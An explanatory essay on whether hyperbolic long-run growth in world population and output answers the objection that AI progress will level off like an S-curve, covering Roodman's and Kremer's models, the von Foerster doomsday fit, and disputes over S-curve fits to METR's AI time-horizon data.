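# Long-run hyperbolic growth as a reply to the S-curve objection about AI

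## Four growth curves and the argument they enter

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the growing quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. On one reading of the historical record, the world's population and economic output grew this way for thousands of years, until about the mid-twentieth century. Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could restart this process, and they use this argument to answer a common objection to forecasts of rapid change from AI.

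The objection is that technologies follow S-curves, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as they reach their limits, and sceptics expect AI to do the same. Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, gives the slogan as "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-curves) and accepts that it is true, since no process can grow for ever. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, support the objection with data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The data measure the length of task, in human working time, that leading models can complete half the time. METR read the trend as exponential, but Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve and found that its midpoint, after which gains shrink, had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They still consider continued exponential progress plausible, and offer their curve mainly as a warning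 that the forecasts are fragile. Alexander puts this example at the top of his list of trends that forecasters expected to flatten too early.

That dispute is about one measure of one technology, while the hyperbolic reply is about the whole human economy. Following the reply takes a little mathematics.

### Levels, growth rates and doubling times

A level is how much of something there is. Gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, was about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). A growth rate is the percentage by which a level rises in a year. For the world economy, it has been about 3% since 1900 (Davidson 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*). A level can keep rising while its growth rate falls. An economy whose growth rate drops from 4% to 3% is still getting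 bigger, and if it is large enough, it adds more dollars each year than it used to. The doubling time is the number of years a level takes to double, which at a steady growth rate is roughly 70 divided by the percentage.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. That amount is a shrinking share of the total, so the growth rate falls and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time never changes. In Roodman's example, the number of people carrying a virus doubles every week, so the growth rate is 100% a week whether ten people carry it or ten million. A savings account paying 0.1% a year also grows exponentially, even though "exponential" tends to mean "very fast" in everyday speech.

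Logistic growth is the S-curve. A standard example is the total number of cases in an epidemic, which grows almost exponentially while nearly everyone can still be infected, slows as fewer people are left to infect, and stops when none are left. In the simplest equation for it, the growth rate is k × (1 − y/K), where y is the level, K is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. While y is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. Halfway to the ceiling, at the inflection point, the growth rate has dropped to half its initial value and the yearly additions are at their largest. Ge and colleagues were looking for this point in the METR series. After it, the level can nearly double again as it approaches K, but it never reaches K.

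In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate instead rises with the level, and each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took.

All four curves in the table start at 100 with a growth rate of 3% a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 800. The hyperbolic curve accelerates as strongly as world output has, by Roodman's estimate.

| Curve | From 100 to 200 | From 200 to 400 | From 400 to 800 |
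|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 33 years | 67 years | 133 years |
| Exponential | 23 years | 23 years | 23 years |
| Logistic | 25 years | 32 years | never |
| Hyperbolic | 19 years | 13 years | 9 years |

The curves separate slowly. After 20 years the logistic curve is at 177, the exponential at 182 and the hyperbolic at 207, and noisy measurements could easily make them hard to tell apart. Ge and colleagues likewise think that data alone cannot rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth in AI. Choosing between the curves early on requires a reason to believe in one mechanism over another.

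### The hyperbolic equation

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his essay, writes hyperbolic growth as

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the level, dy/dt is the amount added per year, and s is a constant that sets the pace. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. The scale exponent B determines how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. Roodman's preferred estimate of B for world output since 10,000 BCE is 0.55, so each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46.

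A positive B also implies that the parts of the system affect one another. If an exponentially growing population splits into two isolated halves, each half still grows at the old rate. But if a hyperbolic economy with B = 0.55 splits this way, each half grows at only about 0.68 times the old rate because it is smaller. Hyperbolic growth must therefore come from something that people gain from being connected.

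The equation has a strange property, which a short calculation brings out. Instead of y, follow the quantity y^(−B), which gets smaller as y gets larger. Under the equation it falls by the same amount, s·B, every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line reaches zero on a definite date, and y^(−B) can only be zero if y is infinite. Starting from a level y₀, the wait is y₀^(−B)/(s·B) years. Since the growth rate at the start is s·y₀^B, this simplifies to

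time left = 1/(B × current growth rate)

The date at which the formula gives an infinite value is the finite-time singularity.

If an economy grows at 3% a year today and B = 0.55, the time left is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. The first doubling takes about 19 years, compared with 23 at a steady 3%, because the growth rate rises along the way. Each later doubling takes about 0.68 times as long as the one before, so the next four take about 13, 9, 6 and 4 years. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 61 years, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one. At a constant 3%, the economy would be only about six times its starting size after 61 years.

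Most of the acceleration comes late. After 54 years and six doublings, the hyperbolic economy is 64 times its original size and is growing at just under 30% a year, close to Davidson's threshold for "explosive growth", which is a world economy expanding by 30% a year or more. The early growth looks like stagnation. At a growth rate of 0.1% a year, the same B gives a wait of about 1,800 years, and the first doubling alone takes nearly six centuries.

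The result also depends heavily on B. With growth at 3% today, a B of 1 puts the singularity 33 years away and a B of 0.1 puts it 333 years away. The example only illustrates the formula, since it assumes the economy is now on a hyperbolic path, which has yet to be shown.

### Why no one takes the infinity literally

No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on AI systems that help to build their successors, Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone in the field believes growth would actually reach infinity. Ord notes that even Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a "technological singularity", doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

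Researchers treat the infinity as a warning about the formula. In his essay, Roodman compares this to classical physics, whose equations work well at ordinary speeds but become inaccurate near the speed of light. An infinite prediction shows that a model is being used outside the range in which it is accurate, and that a factor missing from the model must take over somewhere before the singularity. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who write that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

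Delay is one such factor. People need time to adopt an invention, but the equation treats growth as a continuous flow, in which every new idea raises output at once and the extra output immediately leads to more ideas. Ord shows that if each trip round the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, however short, output stays finite, because only a finite number of trips fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Output can reach infinity by a given date only if the time per trip shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit.

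He illustrates this with a toy case from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster and run on those computers themselves. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. In practice, building a new generation of chips takes some irreducible time, so the doubling times eventually stop halving.

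Growth with a delay can still be superexponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising, without reaching infinity at a finite date. Ord gives the example of a loop of fixed length in which each step adds the square of the current level. Its output eventually exceeds every exponential but is finite on every date. Critics who point out that reaching infinity is impossible show that the hyperbola must fail at some point, but not that growth must stay near 3% until then. Physical limits, which the simple equation also leaves out, could constrain growth much earlier.

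Ord points out that a hyperbola, like an exponential, may turn out to be the lower part of a larger S-curve. He adds that it will probably stop fitting sooner than an exponential would, though not necessarily at a lower level. Proponents of the hyperbolic reply and of the S-curve objection can both accept that there is a ceiling and still disagree about how high it is and how quickly the economy might approach it.

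### The reply in five premises

The reply to S-curve scepticism combines a claim about technologies, an account of economic history and a forecast about AI. The claim about technologies can at most remove the objection, because an economy with no known ceiling may still grow slowly. The reason to expect faster growth has to come from the history, and it applies to the future only if AI plays the right role in the mechanism behind past growth. The full argument has five premises.

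1. Ceilings on single technologies do not fix a ceiling for the whole. Alexander's example is the airspeed record. Propeller aircraft, jets and later engines each improved until they neared their limits, and the record went on rising for as long as a better kind of engine was ready to take over. In the same way, the economy as a whole might keep growing, or even accelerate, while each technology within it levels off.

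2. The whole grew hyperbolically for millennia. Roodman's series for gross world product begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each. He supposes that the early doublings took thousands of years. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19.

3. The cause was a loop between people and ideas. More people came up with more ideas, better ideas raised output, and for most of history the extra output fed more people. Ideas can do this because they are nonrival: any number of people can use one at the same time without using it up, which is not true of a plough or a field. This premise gives a reason for the pattern, without which a good fit to the past would say little about the future.

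4. The loop broke when output stopped producing people. As societies grew richer their families had fewer children, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and, by Roodman's account, had halved by 2020. Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), relies on this change to reconcile two facts that seem to conflict: world output accelerated over 10,000 years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150.

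5. AI can replace people in the loop, and nothing else binds soon. Holden Karnofsky's essay *The Duplicator* isolates the first half of this premise by imagining a machine that makes instant copies of people. The copies innovate, innovation raises productivity, and higher productivity pays for more copies. AI systems able to do the work of human researchers would play the same part, since a richer economy could build more computers and run more of them. The second half of the premise is that no other scarce input, such as energy, raw materials or the time that experiments take, holds growth near its present rate before the acceleration has become very large.

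## What S-curves in single technologies show about the whole

### Why technologies level off

The S-curve objection relies on a mechanism in which growth feeds on itself until something it depends on runs short. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) criticise forecasts based on S-curves, but they grant that the curves often have a well-understood cause, such as a market with few new customers left, and can fit past data impressively well.

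Some limits are physical. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* gives the example of long-distance communication, which reached the speed of light many decades ago. That large improvement cannot be repeated. Other limits are economic. The airspeed record stands at about 3,500 km/h, which *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives as the limit of the ramjet, the last engine to raise it. According to Alexander, nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. A series of new manufacturing methods cut the price of nails by more than 90%, but no further method has cut it since the mid-twentieth century, and it has risen slightly.

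Sceptics can therefore accept that new technologies sometimes take over from old ones and still argue that no law guarantees the next one. Extending a trend through several generations of technology assumes that inventions which do not yet exist will arrive, and that assumption failed for both the airspeed record and the price of nails.

### An S-curve fitted to AI progress

Ge and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. They took the 15 models in METR's data that were the most capable of their time, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and fitted the curve

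time horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

The time horizon is METR's measure of task length, and σ is the standard S-curve, which rises from 0 to 1. So γ is the ceiling, δ₁ sets the steepness, and δ₂ shifts the curve earlier or later. This is the fit that put the midpoint on 6 June 2025.

The S-curve's mean squared error was about 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair, because METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon while they fitted the horizon itself. On their measure, a 10% error on a two-hour horizon counts 144 times as much as a 50% error on a two-minute horizon. The newest models therefore dominate the fit, and only three of the 15 models were released after the curve's estimated midpoint.

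Their second model has two parts. One is the base language model, which improves with more data and greater size. The other is "reasoning", meaning extra training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024. The two parts multiply:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base capabilities and reasoning follow separate S-curves, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The fit puts the midpoint of the base curve on 21 November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. On this account, METR's apparently smooth exponential was one S-curve followed by another. The two-part forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off.

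Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the model assumes the levelling off. It has only two components, so growth has to stop once both are exhausted. They write that people who know the field should judge whether to expect a third breakthrough as large as reasoning. They also point out that METR's exponential rests on the opposite assumption, that breakthroughs will keep coming. The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, makes the same case and also calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

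### Alexander's reply, and the models that came next

Alexander replied in May 2026 that forecasters tend to expect a trend to bend just when they are studying it. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to level out, but they kept falling. Forecasts of solar power repeatedly showed installations flattening, but they kept growing. He counts the fit by Ge and colleagues as another example because the next model released after their analysis departed from their curve.

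Later results widened the gap. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, lists Claude Mythos, added in May 2026, as the last point on METR's chart. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives that model a horizon of at least 16 hours.

By a rough calculation, Claude Mythos's time horizon is more than double the fitted curve's ceiling. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, two months after the curve's estimated midpoint, so it should have been more than halfway to the ceiling. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about seven hours at most. The two-part model's forecast was also too low. It roughly follows METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, and on that trend GPT-5's 214 minutes would have grown to only about seven hours by March 2026,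 when METR evaluated Claude Mythos.

These figures are not exactly comparable because METR has revised its tasks and methods, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* also questions how useful the measure is and proposes different estimates. But the gap is too large for small revisions to close, and the plateau that the simple S-curve predicted for 2025 did not happen.

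For trends that nobody understands well, Alexander proposes Lindy's Law as a default, which is to expect a process to last about as long again as it already has. If the current era of AI scaling began in 2019, it was seven years old when he wrote, so the default estimate is another seven years. In the version he uses, the chance of lasting at least t more years is 7/(7 + t). For two years this is 7/9, which leaves a 22% chance that the trend ends sooner.

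The result depends on which process is timed. Someone who accepts the two-part model would count from the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. That process was 20 months old in May 2026, so the same formula gives a 55% chance that it ends within two years. Sandberg and colleagues think rules like this can help date the midpoint of an S-curve when its start is known, but they advise caution.

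Alexander also takes his examples from a list of famous mistakes, so they do not show how often early predictions of a plateau turn out to be right. He mainly asks anyone who expects AI progress to level off soon to supply either a model of what drives that progress or a reason to depart from the Lindy default. That is reasonable, but it is not evidence that progress will continue for long, let alone that the world economy will accelerate, since AI time horizons could keep doubling for years while GWP grew at 3%.

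### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

The problem with the 2025 midpoint is common to S-curves fitted before the data have clearly bent. Sandberg and colleagues write the growth rate of any S-curve as k × H(y), where H is a damping factor that falls from 1 to 0, like the bracket in the logistic equation. Early on, H is very close to 1, so the data contain plenty of information about the initial growth rate k but almost none about H.

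Suppose two logistic curves start at 1 with the same growth rate k, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000. When the first reaches 10, the second has reached 10.9. A forecaster at that point would have to distinguish between ceilings that differ tenfold from a 9% difference in the data, without knowing k exactly.

With perfect measurements, three points would be enough to identify a logistic curve. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Constance Crozier generated data from a known S-curve, added noise, and refitted the curve as more points came in. Even with more than 40 points, well into the steep middle section, the fitted curve was still wrong. It matched the original only once the data began to level off.

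More data would not necessarily help, because the logistic shape is itself a guess. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve in which H stays at exactly 1 until the level reaches half the ceiling and only then begins to fall. Up to that point the curve is a pure exponential, so even unlimited perfect measurements from the early part could not distinguish a ceiling of 100 from one of a million.

This can easily happen in practice. The first people to buy a new product may differ from everyone else, and then their behaviour is a poor guide to how many others will buy it. In one of the paper's simulations, a disease spreads through a population with a small group (10%) and a large one (90%). In one run 80% of the large group is immune, and in the other nobody in it is. The small group's parameters also differ between the runs, in a way that makes the two case curves indistinguishable for 18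 days before they diverge sharply.

S-curves fitted too early tend to set the ceiling too low. According to Sandberg and colleagues, they usually place the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Forecasts of an imminent peak have appeared ever since, and as of 2021 production was still rising. A July 2020 paper used a logistic model and machine learning to predict that COVID-19 would peak that October and infect 14.12 million people in total. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, there had been at least ten times as many cases.

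They usually advise treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound. They also pass on a suggestion from Theodore Modis, who has written on the strengths and weaknesses of S-curves: fit the data several times with different weights and keep the highest ceiling. The best remedy is to know the ceiling from another source. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, and a product cannot reach more than 100% of households. No comparable ceiling is known for AI capabilities or world economic output.

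The same problem affects anyone who extends a hyperbola. In the comments on *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, the post that preceded the paper, a reader asked whether the argument also applies to seemingly superexponential trends such as GDP. The author replied "Possibly" and wondered what the equivalent of the damping factor would be. If world output did grow hyperbolically for 10,000 years, a good fit to those years would still contain little information about the level at which growth must slow. Uncertainty about the ceiling undermines a confident forecast of a plateau without supporting a confident forecast of explosive growth.

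### Stacking S-curves

Suppose an economy grows only through a series of technologies, each beginning as the last one finishes. Each technology follows an S-curve, doubles total output, and then adds no further growth. Every technology levels off, as the sceptic expects, but the path of total output depends on how quickly new ones arrive.

| Time between technologies | Gaps in years | Fifth doubling complete | Growth by year 60 |
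|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | year 100 | 8-fold |
| Each gap 0.68 times the last | 20, 13.6, 9.2, 6.3, 4.3 | year 53 | 256-fold |
| Each gap 1.5 times the last | 20, 30, 45, 68, 101 | year 264 | 4-fold |

With constant gaps, output doubles every 20 years. Its path has small waves, but the underlying trend (the envelope) is exponential, at about 3.5% a year.

With shrinking gaps, the envelope is hyperbolic. The factor of 0.68 comes from Roodman's estimate of B = 0.55, which implies that each doubling takes 0.68 times as long as the one before. Starting at 20 years, the gaps add up to 20/(1 − 0.68), or about 63 years. The formula requires infinitely many technologies by then, so the sequence has to break earlier.

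If the gaps keep lengthening, output keeps rising without limit, but its growth rate falls towards zero. If each gap were twice as long as the last, growth would be linear.

Every S-curve doubles output, whichever row it belongs to, so someone who studied only the first technology could not tell which of the three economies it came from. The main weakness of the S-curve objection as a claim about the whole economy is that a ceiling on each technology is compatible with exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and growth that fades away, so it is not evidence for any of them.

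### How many S-curves can make one

The example makes two generous assumptions. It supposes that new technologies never run out, and that the hundredth matters as much as the first.

Ge and colleagues prove a result that drops the first assumption. They multiply together a fixed number of S-curves whose midpoints are evenly spaced. With five components, all growing exponentially at the start, the total initially grows five times as fast as any one would alone. Each component almost stops adding to growth after its midpoint, so the growth rate falls to four times that of a single component, then three, and eventually to zero. The total follows one large S-curve, even though progress looks rapid for most of the period. Evenly spaced technologies gave steady exponential growth in the table only because new ones kept coming.

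Dropping the second assumption has a similar effect. Suppose a new technology arrives every 20 years forever, but the first raises output by 100%, the second by 50%, the third by 25%, and so on. After the third, output is 2 × 1.5 × 1.25 = 3.75 times its starting level, and it never reaches 4.8 times that level, however many more arrive. Output can therefore level off even if new technologies never stop arriving, if each raises it by a smaller percentage than the one before.

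A commenter on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), which questions whether growth before modern times was hyperbolic, suggested that "many s-curves can also give rise to one big s-curve". The commenter was replying to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who favours continuous acceleration, and argued that most industries grow fast, reach a plateau and then often decline. On this view, a history full of sudden small-scale advances would be some evidence that the large-scale record also consists of a few big jumps, with no smooth acceleration linking them.

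Christiano disagreed about the facts. He saw fairly continuous productivity gains in semiconductors, farming, batteries and manufacturing generally, lasting decades or centuries. He accepted that adoption is more likely to follow an S-curve, since it cannot exceed 100%, but he thought productivity was the better analogy for economic growth. Another participant supported him by citing studies of long-run trends, including one by Nagy and colleagues (2013) in which the prices of certain chemicals follow an exponential for more than 30 years. The first commenter thought many of the lines in a related study's graphs did appear to level off, but admitted that judging by eye was not enough and that someone would need to run proper regressions.

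Regressions might not settle the question. The commenter pointed out that industries supply one another, so an industry's products can keep getting cheaper because its inputs do, long after its own methods have stopped improving. Steady progress in a single industry may therefore already be the sum of many S-curves in others. Growth in aggregates can also slow, as world population growth has.

The disagreement is therefore about how often new technologies arrive, how large their gains are, and what determines both. If the easiest discoveries were used up, new technologies would arrive less often or bring smaller gains. A growing number of people looking for new ideas would have the opposite effect. The hyperbolic reply works only if the second effect is stronger, with each advance supporting enough additional inventors to bring the next one sooner.

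## More people, more ideas, more people: von Foerster and Kremer

### The doomsday equation

In 1960 three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* about the growth of world population. Roodman credits them with first noticing how well a hyperbolic equation fits it. They collected 24 estimates of the number of people alive at dates between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted the curve

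population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The bracket is the number of years left until late 2026. Since the exponent is almost exactly 1, population roughly doubles whenever the time left halves. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that the singularity would fall on Friday 13 November 2026, which they called "doomsday". Their fit gives a scale exponent of B = 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so the growth rate of population was roughly proportional to population itself.

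Biologists usually expect population growth to slow as members compete for food and space, which produces a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people differ from fruit flies because they can communicate and form coalitions against the hazards of nature. A larger coalition might protect its members better, so population would grow faster as it got larger. They did not explain in economic terms how this would work.

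The table compares their formula with later estimates. The figures up to 1990 are those the economist Michael Kremer used in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the rest are rounded United Nations figures.

| Year | Formula (millions) | Estimated population (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 170 |
| 1000 | 187 | 265 |
| 1500 | 362 | 425 |
| 1800 | 833 | 900 |
| 1900 | 1,480 | 1,625 |
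| 1950 | 2,430 | 2,516 |
| 1990 | 5,030 | 5,333 |
| 2000 | 6,900 | 6,200 |
| 2020 | 26,600 | 7,900 |
| Start of 2026 | 205,000 | 8,300 |

The formula is within 10% of the estimates from 1800 to 1990 but is less accurate for the distant past. Kremer lists estimates for year 1 that range from 133 million to 300 million, all well above the formula's 95 million.

The formula worked as a forecast for more than three decades. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. Population then quickly fell behind. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the change to around 2000, by which time families in most of the world were having fewer children. In October 2026, five weeks before doomsday,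 the population is about 8.3 billion and growing by a little under 1% a year.

Kremer thinks the three engineers presumably made their prediction in jest, and parts of the article support him. Their formula, run backwards, puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. But they also had a serious purpose, to argue for deliberate control of population growth. They thought the date was accurate to within about five and a half years, but it depends heavily on the exact shape of the curve. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a curve with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99, which puts doomsday around 2100, also fits reasonably well.

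In his essay for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Roodman says that the failure should make forecasters humble, but he does not think it settles the matter. He asks what to make of good models of the past that project an impossible future. Andrey Korotayev and others have since fitted versions of the same curve to long series for population or world output. Roodman complains that these studies do not describe their methods precisely and apparently give no standard errors, so it is hard to tell how strongly the data support the fitted curves. The studies also leave open why population would have grown this way.

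### Kremer's model, step by step

Kremer offered an economic explanation that combined two older ideas. Thomas Malthus had argued that the food supply limits population. Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon had argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors.

The model begins with production. Output Y depends on technology A, population p and land T:

Y = A × p^α × T^(1−α)

The exponent α is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly output responds to labour. The amount of land is fixed, so Kremer sets T to 1. Dividing output by population gives income per person:

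y = A × p^(α−1)

The exponent α − 1 is negative, so unless technology improves, more people on the same land means less income per person. If α is 2/3, doubling the population raises output by 59% and cuts income per person by 21%.

Next comes the Malthusian assumption. Population grows when income per person is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. In the simple version it adjusts at once, so income is always at ȳ. Putting ȳ into the last equation and solving for population gives

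p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 2/3, this exponent is 3. Technology that is twice as good then supports eight times as many people, all as poor as before. For small changes, a 1% improvement in technology allows 3% more people, or in general

growth rate of population = growth rate of technology / (1−α)

The third step is about invention. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Because ideas are nonrival, twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast:

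growth rate of technology = g × p

Here g is the research productivity of one person. Substituting this into the previous equation gives the result:

growth rate of population = g × p / (1−α)

Population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so B is exactly 1, as in von Foerster's fit. This result depends on both parts of the feedback loop between population and technology. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population size, population would grow exponentially. If technology did not improve at all, population would level off, as in the biologists' logistic curve.

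Populous countries have often been poor and technologically backward, which is an obvious objection to the model. Kremer replies that ideas cross borders, even if slowly. Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) despite having fewer people, because Belgians are better able to use inventions made elsewhere. The model therefore applies to the whole group of people who share ideas, which for most purposes is the world.

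Poverty might also make people less inventive. If a country's population rises because attitudes to children change, income per person falls, and the larger population could produce fewer ideas in total. Kremer calculates that with α at 2/3, this happens only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. In his model, the problem does not arise over the long run, because population grows only after technology can support more people. Income per person and each person's inventiveness therefore stay the same as the population grows.

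### When harder ideas remove the hyperbola

The simple model assumes that a given number of people always improves technology by the same percentage. Charles Jones, an economist who studies growth, argued that this was arbitrary. Inventors who have already found the easy ideas may struggle to keep up the pace. Kremer therefore also works with a more general equation:

growth rate of technology = g × p^ψ × A^(φ−1)

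The exponent ψ (psi) describes how the number of people looking for ideas affects the rate at which they find them. If it is 1, twice as many people find ideas twice as fast. It could be higher, because people in large groups can specialise and learn from one another, or lower, because they duplicate each other's work. The idea-returns parameter φ (phi) describes how existing technology affects that rate. At φ = 1 the equation is the same as before. At any lower value, the percentage growth rate of technology keeps falling if the number of inventors stays constant.

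In the Malthusian world, A is proportional to p^(1−α), since technology has to improve that much to feed p people. Replacing A in the general equation gives a population growth rate proportional to p^B, with

B = ψ − (1−φ)(1−α)

The first term is how much having more inventors speeds up growth. The second is how much the better technology needed to support them slows growth, when that technology makes further ideas harder to find. Growth is hyperbolic only if the first term is larger than the second.

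With ψ = 1 and α = 0.6, a φ of 0.5 gives B = 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Ideas get harder to find, but growth is still strongly hyperbolic. A φ of −2.1 gives B = 1 − 3.1 × 0.4 = −0.24. Growth is then no longer hyperbolic, and each doubling of population cuts the growth rate by about 15%.

The estimate φ = −2.1 comes from modern research data. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity, the growth rate that a given research effort produces. In the United States it falls by half every 13 years, or about 5.3% a year. If technology improves by about 1.7% a year, then 1 − φ is roughly 5.3/1.7, or 3.1. On this estimate, when technology doubles, the same research effort produces about one-ninth of the previous growth rate.

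In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel objects that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if a key parameter is estimated from more recent data. He adds that the estimation method matters, so a defender of the model can begin a reply there.

Kremer also used modern data, but he measured research effort by population. In the long run the growth rate of technology can stay constant only if p^ψ grows as fast as A^(1−φ), which requires

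growth rate of technology = ψ × growth rate of population / (1−φ)

If technology grows at 2% a year and population at 1%, a ψ of 1 gives φ = 0.5. Kremer's values are φ = 2/5 and ψ = 6/5 because he also requires the two parameters to give B = 1 for the historical period. That requirement assumes the hyperbola, so his values cannot be independent evidence for it.

The two estimates of φ differ so much mainly because the number of researchers has grown much faster than population. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy describes 80 years in which the number of researchers grew exponentially while the growth rate of income per person stayed constant. Counting everyone as an inventor misses the growing share of people who do research for a living, which makes the estimate of φ too high. Counting only modern research leaves out the farmers and craftsmen who improved technology in earlier centuries.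 If many such people later became, or were replaced by, professional researchers, total inventive effort grew more slowly than the number of professionals, and −2.1 is too low. Neither estimate is strong evidence about φ in 3000 BCE, when it may have been different.

A stronger answer concerns land. In the formula for B, 1 − α is land's share of production, so α = 0.6 means a share of 40%. Kremer calls one-third a "generous" estimate, even for poor farming economies. He also shows what happens when the model includes capital, such as tools and animals, and capital grows along with output. The formula becomes

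B = ψ − (1−φ) × land's share

so labour can keep its exponent of 0.6 while land's share is much smaller than 0.4.

| ψ | φ | Land's share | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | any | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −2.1 | 0.4 | −0.24 |
| 1 | −2.1 | 1/3 | −0.03 |
| 1 | −2.1 | 0.1 | 0.69 |

Even at φ = −2.1, growth is hyperbolic if land's share is below about 32%. At 10%, one of the values Kremer considers, B is higher than Roodman's estimate for world output. Roodman points out more generally that growth can accelerate while returns to research fall, as long as increasing all inputs, including technology, by the same proportion raises output by a larger proportion. The modern estimate of φ therefore does not refute Kremer's model. But with that estimate, theory no longer seems to guarantee a hyperbola, since at a land share of 30% B would be only 0.07 and growth would be almost exponential.

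Garfinkel also worries that the model exaggerates the role of innovation before modern times. From what he has read, much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 CE came from new crops, first an early-ripening rice from Champa (in present-day Vietnam) and later plants from the Americas. People also terraced hills and turned marshes into rice paddies, so the amount of usable land was not fixed. Roodman replies that economists use "technology" for anything that raises the output from given inputs, including institutions and culture, and that larger populations may try out more of these too. This broad definition covers the imported crops, but it makes the claim that people produce "ideas" much harder to check.

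Garfinkel also describes a thought experiment that he admits is unfair. If φ is a little below 1, and as many people had lived in 10,000 BCE as in 2020, the model implies that those hunter-gatherers would soon have been innovating faster than people do now, because they would have had as many potential inventors and all the easy ideas still to find. Few historians would believe this. Schools, writing and scientific institutions presumably affect how many ideas a person has, and the model leaves them out unless research productivity g can change over time.

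### Testing the model on a million years of population

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990. For each of 37 periods, he compared the population at the start with the average growth rate until the next estimate. In the simplest regression, each additional billion people was associated with a growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.026. The fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. The results were similar when he left out the data from before 200 BCE.

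That regression assumes the exponent B is 1. Kremer also estimated B from the data, giving more weight to longer periods because temporary disasters tend to average out over them. He got 1.03 (standard error 0.081), or 1.22 (standard error 0.112) when he left out the last two periods, in which smaller families may already have slowed growth. Without the weights, the two estimates are 1.43 and 0.91. All four are far above zero, but they differ by more than their standard errors would suggest. Kremer advises taking them "with a grain of salt", because a wide range of exponents fits the data almost equally well.

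The early population figures are unreliable, and some are little better than guesses. Kremer argues that random errors should make his result harder to find. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth from that date to the next looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly, whereas he found that they grew slowly. This argument does not apply if the compilers filled gaps using their own theory of population growth, though Kremer thinks the theory implicit in his main source would also have biased the figures against his model.

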